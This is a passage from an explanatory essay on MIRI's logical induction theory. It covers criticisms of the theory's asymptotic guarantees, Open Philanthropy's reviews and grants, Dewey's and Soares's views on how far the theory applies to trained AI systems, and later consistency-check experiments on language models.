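The essay compared LIA to an "author-bot" that writes by generating every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order. Kosoy replied that the comparison overlooks Occam's razor, because simple traders are likely to be more useful than complicated ones, and LIA can give them more weight. For example, it can weight each trader by 2 to the power of minus the length of its program, as Solomonoff induction does with hypotheses.

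The two then argued over a comparison with structural risk minimisation, a method for deciding how complicated a model to fit, such as what degree of polynomial to use. The method works through classes of increasing complexity and balances a better fit against the greater risk of fitting noise. The classes could come in any order if data were unlimited, since the right one would turn up eventually, but the order is crucial when data is limited. In structural risk minimisation, nostalgebraist stressed, the order comes from the mathematics, because the complexity of the class appears in the formula for the error, while the order of LIA's list has no comparable justification.

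Kosoy thought the difference was smaller. Putting low-degree polynomials first works because most functions people meet in practice are fairly smooth. That is a prior judgement about the world, and so is a preference for short programs. But Kosoy did not know whether logical inductors built on different programming languages would end up with similar prices.

Even so, both thought that a version of LIA with a well-chosen order might perform well. But nostalgebraist thought that results about particular orders would then be the "real determinants" of success in practice, and that the criterion would explain little of it. The mistake bound supports this view, because moving a trader from 100th to 10th in the order divides the limit on its winnings by 2⁹⁰, yet the market satisfies the criterion either way.

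A bad allocation of wealth can even do permanent harm. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between taking $5 and taking $10. He describes an inductor that meets the criterion and is built much like LIA, but in which one trader starts with most of the wealth and uses it to hold down the estimated value of taking $10. The agent therefore keeps taking $5. Bets about what would happen if it took $10 are never tested, so the trader never loses its money and the agent never discovers the mistake.

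### Waiting times that no program can calculate

Alex Mennen, another contributor to the thread, made a more damaging objection. Mennen argued that an asymptotic result is encouraging when similar results usually come with good finite ones. An algorithm that takes n¹² steps is too slow to use, but it gives some hope of a faster one. An exponential algorithm gives much less hope if the problem is known to have no polynomial one. Mennen thought logical induction roughly resembled the second case, except that the obstacle is to computing the answer at all, not just quickly.

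The obstacle concerns the limits to which prices converge. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and name a day after which the price of φ stays within 25 cents of its final value. One could then sort all sentences into two groups:

1. Run the program to get the day for φ.
2. Run the market until that day and look up the price of φ.
3. Put φ in the "accept" group if the price is above 50 cents, and otherwise in the "reject" group.

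A provable sentence has a final price of $1, so on the named day it costs at least 75 cents and the procedure accepts it. A refutable sentence has a final price of $0, so it costs at most 25 cents and the procedure rejects it. The accepted sentences would then form a computable set containing every provable sentence and no refutable one.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no program that always halts can accept every provable sentence and reject every refutable one. Given any candidate program, Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence σ that is true exactly when the program rejects σ. If the program rejects σ, Peano arithmetic can prove σ by checking the program's finite run, so the program has rejected a provable sentence. If the program accepts σ, the same check refutes σ, so the program has accepted a refutable sentence. A program that could compute how long to wait for an accurate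 price on every sentence would make this sorting possible, so no such program exists.

Faster hardware or a cleverer way of computing each day's prices would not remove this obstacle. Mennen drew an analogy to a randomised algorithm that is right only slightly more than half the time. Repeating it and taking the majority answer works in principle, but if the margin is small enough, this takes too many runs to be practical, however fast each run is.

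The argument applies to every computable method whose confidence tends to 100% in theorems and to zero in refutable sentences, including a program that only searches for proofs and refutations. It gives no reason to prefer a rival to logical induction. But it means that Garrabrant and colleagues' result that their algorithm "learns all logical facts" in the limit is no evidence that its prices will be accurate early enough for anyone to use them.

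The case for useful prices at finite times therefore rests on the other theorems, such as provability induction, which concern the price of the nth sentence on day n. Mennen granted that these are interesting, but they too guarantee only that a pattern holds "eventually". The proof about sorting sentences does not show that these waiting times are also impossible to calculate. Mennen claimed only that the theorems give little evidence that the patterns can appear within a reasonable time. The mistake bound eases this concern slightly, since it limits how much the market can lose to a given trader in the meantime.

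Kosoy responded by focusing less on formal logic than on forecasting, where a reasoner predicts a stream of observations. The essay's author thought the lack of convergence rates mattered even more in forecasting.

### How long a day takes

Even a theorem that named the day would leave open how much computing that day requires. The criterion sets no limit on it.

LIA is very slow, and some of that slowness is unavoidable. Suppose a program could compute a market's prices for day n in time polynomial in n. An efficiently computable trader could then run that program to learn each day's exact prices before trading. Each day, it could look at the paradoxical sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. The trader could work out whether the sentence is true, buy a share if it is and sell one if not, and gain at least 50 cents each time. By waiting for the deductive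 process to confirm each result before trading again, it would limit its risk and exploit the market. Every logical inductor must therefore take more than polynomial time.

A designer could aim for a faster market by guarding against a narrower class of traders, but would lose the theorems that depend on the traders left out. Eisenstat used logical induction in research and hoped the work would bear on practical algorithms, but thought it unlikely that any practical algorithm would look much like LIA. LIA has to find a fixed point every day, which is very hard when the function is known only to be continuous.

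Later work has extended the theory, but it still depends on the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues' 2023 theorem on rewards concerns long-run averages, and Kusum's 2026 calibration theorem describes what happens after enough predictions.

### One deductive process or all of them

A separate criticism is that the paper defines its criterion for one deductive process at a time. A forum commenter later argued that the interesting property is that a single algorithm meets the criterion for every deductive process.

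Suppose a deductive process refutes the kth sentence on a list on day 2k, and a programmer who knows this builds a market that prices every sentence on the list at zero from the start. The prices are perfect, although the market has learned nothing. Under the paper's definition, a trader can still exploit this market by taking one free share of the kth sentence on day k. On day 100, the process has not yet refuted sentences 51 to 100, so those shares are worth $50 in some plausible world. On day 1,000, the figure is $500. The trader can never lose money because the shares are free, but every share eventually becomes worthless.

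If the definition were weakened so that paper gains like these did not count, some markets whose prices never change would satisfy it for a single deductive process, even though their success would come from the programmer's foreknowledge rather than from learning. The commenter recalled a result that the original and weakened criteria select the same algorithms, perhaps under some further technical assumptions, when an algorithm has to work for every deductive process. LIA meets this requirement because it takes the deductive process as an input and the main theorem holds for all of them. The requirement excludes algorithms that succeed through foreknowledge, but it does not limit how long the remaining algorithms may take to learn.

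## Whether the theory bears on AI systems as they are built

Even if the theory guaranteed a date by which a logical inductor would learn each pattern, it might be of no use to AI developers, because they do not derive their systems from a definition of good reasoning. They choose a network and a training objective, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the trained network reasons, and its methods need not resemble a market of traders. Theorems about logical inductors may therefore never apply to such a system.

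### What Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016

Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, examined this objection in 2016 while considering a grant to MIRI. Its technical advisers and outside academics reviewed five results in agent foundations that MIRI had submitted. The advisers largely agreed that such work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research. Its reasons included doubt about its own assessment and recognition of MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem.

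The result in "Logical Induction" was one of the five, but no outside academic reviewed it because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. MIRI presented it in person to two people, the adviser Paul Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey. Open Philanthropy's published reviews cover three other papers, and the funder said it would remain uncertain about the new result until it could examine a written version.

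Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that two of those three papers did lead to logical induction. One gave a method for assigning probabilities consistent with logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 100%. The other gave a method for learning frequencies, such as how often a digit appears in pi. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and attempts to combine them produced logical induction. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was compelling on its own.

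Some of the criticism still applies. One internal reviewer pointed out that a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it is suitably uncertain. A system with a long-run guarantee may declare itself certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the error with more computing time. The reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common way of training agents by reward. Researchers found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and correcting this bias improved the results of modern systems.

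Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) also briefly states the sceptics' position. A reviewer of the third paper, on theorem-proving software that reasons about itself, expected developers to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". The reviewer did not think the matter was clear-cut, however, and rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety proposals.

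### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a personal assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's term for agent foundations topics such as logical uncertainty and decision theory. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal agents are unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should worry about an advanced system if they have no description of its workings that makes them confident in it. But he doubted that this kind of theory would supply the description. His rough probabilities were:

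- 25% that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems
- 20% that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems, if little other alignment research took place
- 75% that other approaches, especially training systems to reason as people do, were more promising
- 10% that a mature version would significantly help once those other approaches were taken into account

Dewey's main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest candidates, but he could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found AIXI a useful source of inspiration. He also thought that practical approximations might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. One might be able to describe a neural network as an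 approximation to Solomonoff induction without learning anything about how it works or fails.

He took the shortage of supporters among AI researchers as further evidence. MIRI's distance from academia could explain some of the shortage, but researchers had taken up other MIRI topics, such as how to build systems that accept correction.

Dewey instead favoured training a system on human demonstrations of reasoning, or on human approval of its reasoning steps. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also consult people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey thought that if a gap in basic theory did matter, it would probably show up in weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. He named logical uncertainty as one of the few parts of MIRI's programme that this approach might need, though he thought that unlikely.

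The percentages are Dewey's personal judgement of a whole research area, and he expected parts of his assessment to be wrong. He also thought a 10% chance was high enough to justify funding some of the work, because few others would pay for it.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI did not expect advanced AI to run on formal logic; Soares wrote that practical systems will "almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because it already has good tools for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". That makes it a simple setting for studying reasoners that cannot work out every consequence of what they know.

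Soares also agreed with the reviewers that, by default, people will not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He attributed the disagreement to being more pessimistic than the funder's advisers about how hard alignment is without that understanding, and more optimistic that basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first.

One reviewer objected that real systems will rely on heuristics. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates a method that fails, the heuristic will probably fail too. His answer is a good reason to look for flaws in an ideal method, but it doesn't resolve Dewey's concern that an approximation to a sound ideal may not be sound.

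Replying to Dewey in 2017, Soares argued that AIXI was a poor test of what theory can do, because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, whose basic theories gave later researchers the right tools. He also compared early mistakes in AI design to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision still causes security flaws. He did not expect every serious flaw in an AI system to end in disaster, and thought the most likely result was a system that did not work.

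Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had set a different standard for success before the 2016 reviews. In comments that Soares appended to his reply, Yudkowsky predicted that techniques for safe AI will have "very simple cores" and that the complicated parts of current results will not carry over to real systems. On this view, logical induction could succeed even if no developer ran anything like LIA. But its influence would then be hard to trace, because only a simple idea would carry over.

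### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2017, sooner than it had expected, with $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for the large grant to MIRI was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and the field generally regarded them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

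Open Philanthropy made the grant without endorsing MIRI's approach. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it saw a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It added that it would not generally make a comparable grant to a laboratory based on one such review alone. The announcement describes the reviewer's reputation but not their arguments, so it is weak evidence on whether the theory applies to trained systems.

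### From beliefs to decisions

An AI system also has to act, but Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm makes no decisions and does not "think about what to think about".

In a reply to the reviewers, Soares described the whole problem of AI as a search for a good input to a function f, which takes an action and returns a number for how good the world would be if the system took that action. The system cannot calculate f exactly and has to estimate it, which is a case of logical uncertainty. A logical inductor could in principle assign a probability to "f(a) is above 0.9" for each action a.

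But LIA could not concentrate its computing time on the actions under consideration. The system also needs a way to interpret "if the system took that action" when its own program guarantees that it won't. Soares's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a program. It seems right for each copy to reason that if it defects, the other will too. But if the program cooperates, "this program defects" is a logical falsehood, like the premise in the Fermat example, and the paper's guarantees don't cover such premises. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues covers decisions, but only one round at a time.

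### Academic standing and MIRI's later course

MIRI said in October 2016 that it was submitting the full paper to journals. The short version appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) still cites the 2016 version.

Most of the later researchers who cite the work extend the theory or recommend it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* also describes how a mature theory of bounded rationality would spare researchers from running machine learning experiments whose outcomes it already predicted. That would directly answer Dewey's complaint about precedents, but the theorems about logical inductors don't predict the outcomes of experiments on trained networks.

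In May 2016, before it released the logical induction paper, MIRI added a research agenda on machine learning alongside agent foundations. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it had grown more pessimistic that alignment research would produce results in time. The 2024 decision was a judgement about how much time was left, and MIRI did not withdraw its claims for the theorems.

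### Betting against language models

The practical work closest to logical induction tests a language model's stated probabilities by betting against them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used such bets to evaluate forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell a bet on each party that pays $1 if it wins, collect $1.20 in total, and pay out at most $1.

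They wrote ten checks of this kind and measured the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against an automated market maker that used the model's probabilities as prices. If a model gives 50% to a statement and 60% to its negation, the guaranteed profit is about one cent, and they counted any profit of at least that size as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites.

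More consistent models also tended to forecast better. The correlation between total guaranteed profit and forecasting error was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions drawn from news articles. Of the individual consistency checks, the one on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation with forecasting error, at 0.92 and 0.71. But error on a general knowledge test also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38, so general ability may explain part of the link.

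Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove the trader's profit. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They point out that even a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

This work does not apply logical induction. Paleka and colleagues base their measure on the theory of prediction markets and do not cite the MIRI paper. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes similar tests, takes its method from de Finetti and mentions logical induction in a footnote as a related criterion for a different setting.

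Dragonevskiy does credit logical induction, along with another theory of bounded reasoners, as the source of an intuition to "put to work at finite, learnable scale". The traders in this work can bet on only a few logically related claims at once. Dragonevskiy first measured how much they could win from four small language models, having decided in advance to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 5 cents per dollar staked. The median was at most 2.4 cents for every model. Dragonevskiy accepted that result for the planned measure, but found larger errors between a claim and its negation and between two ways of asking the same question, and then ran new experiments that targeted those errors.

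The next step was to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions while penalising it for the trader's profit. In two of the four runs the model became consistent in a useless way, either by giving 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Dragonevskiy then added an "anchor", a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known. The guaranteed profits per dollar staked were:

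| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and its negation (median) | $0.237 | $0.282 | $0.118 | $0.0015 |
| Same claim asked in two formats (mean) | $0.097 | $0.116 | $0.137 | $0.041 |

The last column shows that the trader had an effect beyond the anchor's. Accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8% with the anchor and trader and 83.2% with training on facts alone, so consistency did not reduce accuracy. Two of the ten runs still missed the stability standard, one of them narrowly.

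The method worked less well on a model with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy on facts fell to near chance in one of four runs. Before training, this larger model scored as almost perfectly consistent on the original measure, largely because it was nearly certain of almost everything. Dragonevskiy states that the method does not address factual hallucination.

The anchor serves part of the function of a logical inductor's deductive process by supplying facts against which bets can pay off. Otherwise the method only loosely resembles logical induction. The traders check a fixed set of known logical relations, and none of the theorems about logical inductors applies to the trained model. The experiments support the claim that the theory can inspire a training method, but they cover only small models and consistency, and do not test whether the theory helps with alignment.

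### The Riemann hypothesis

"Logical Induction" opens with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a statement with much evidence but no proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

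Claude is a trained model, so training can produce a system that works through very hard mathematics without its developers first deriving it from a theory of logical uncertainty. That counts against any claim that such a theory is necessary for strong mathematical ability. However, MIRI's claim was about alignment, and the proof is a poor test of it. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can accept the result without trusting Claude's judgement or aims, but many decisions that people might hand to an AI system can't be checked this way.

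Even if alignment research needs theory, it does not necessarily need logical induction. Levine shares MIRI's worry about systems that their engineers cannot understand, and calls for new mathematics to address it. But much of the mathematics in Levine's survey is about trained networks, including how they represent concepts and which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data.
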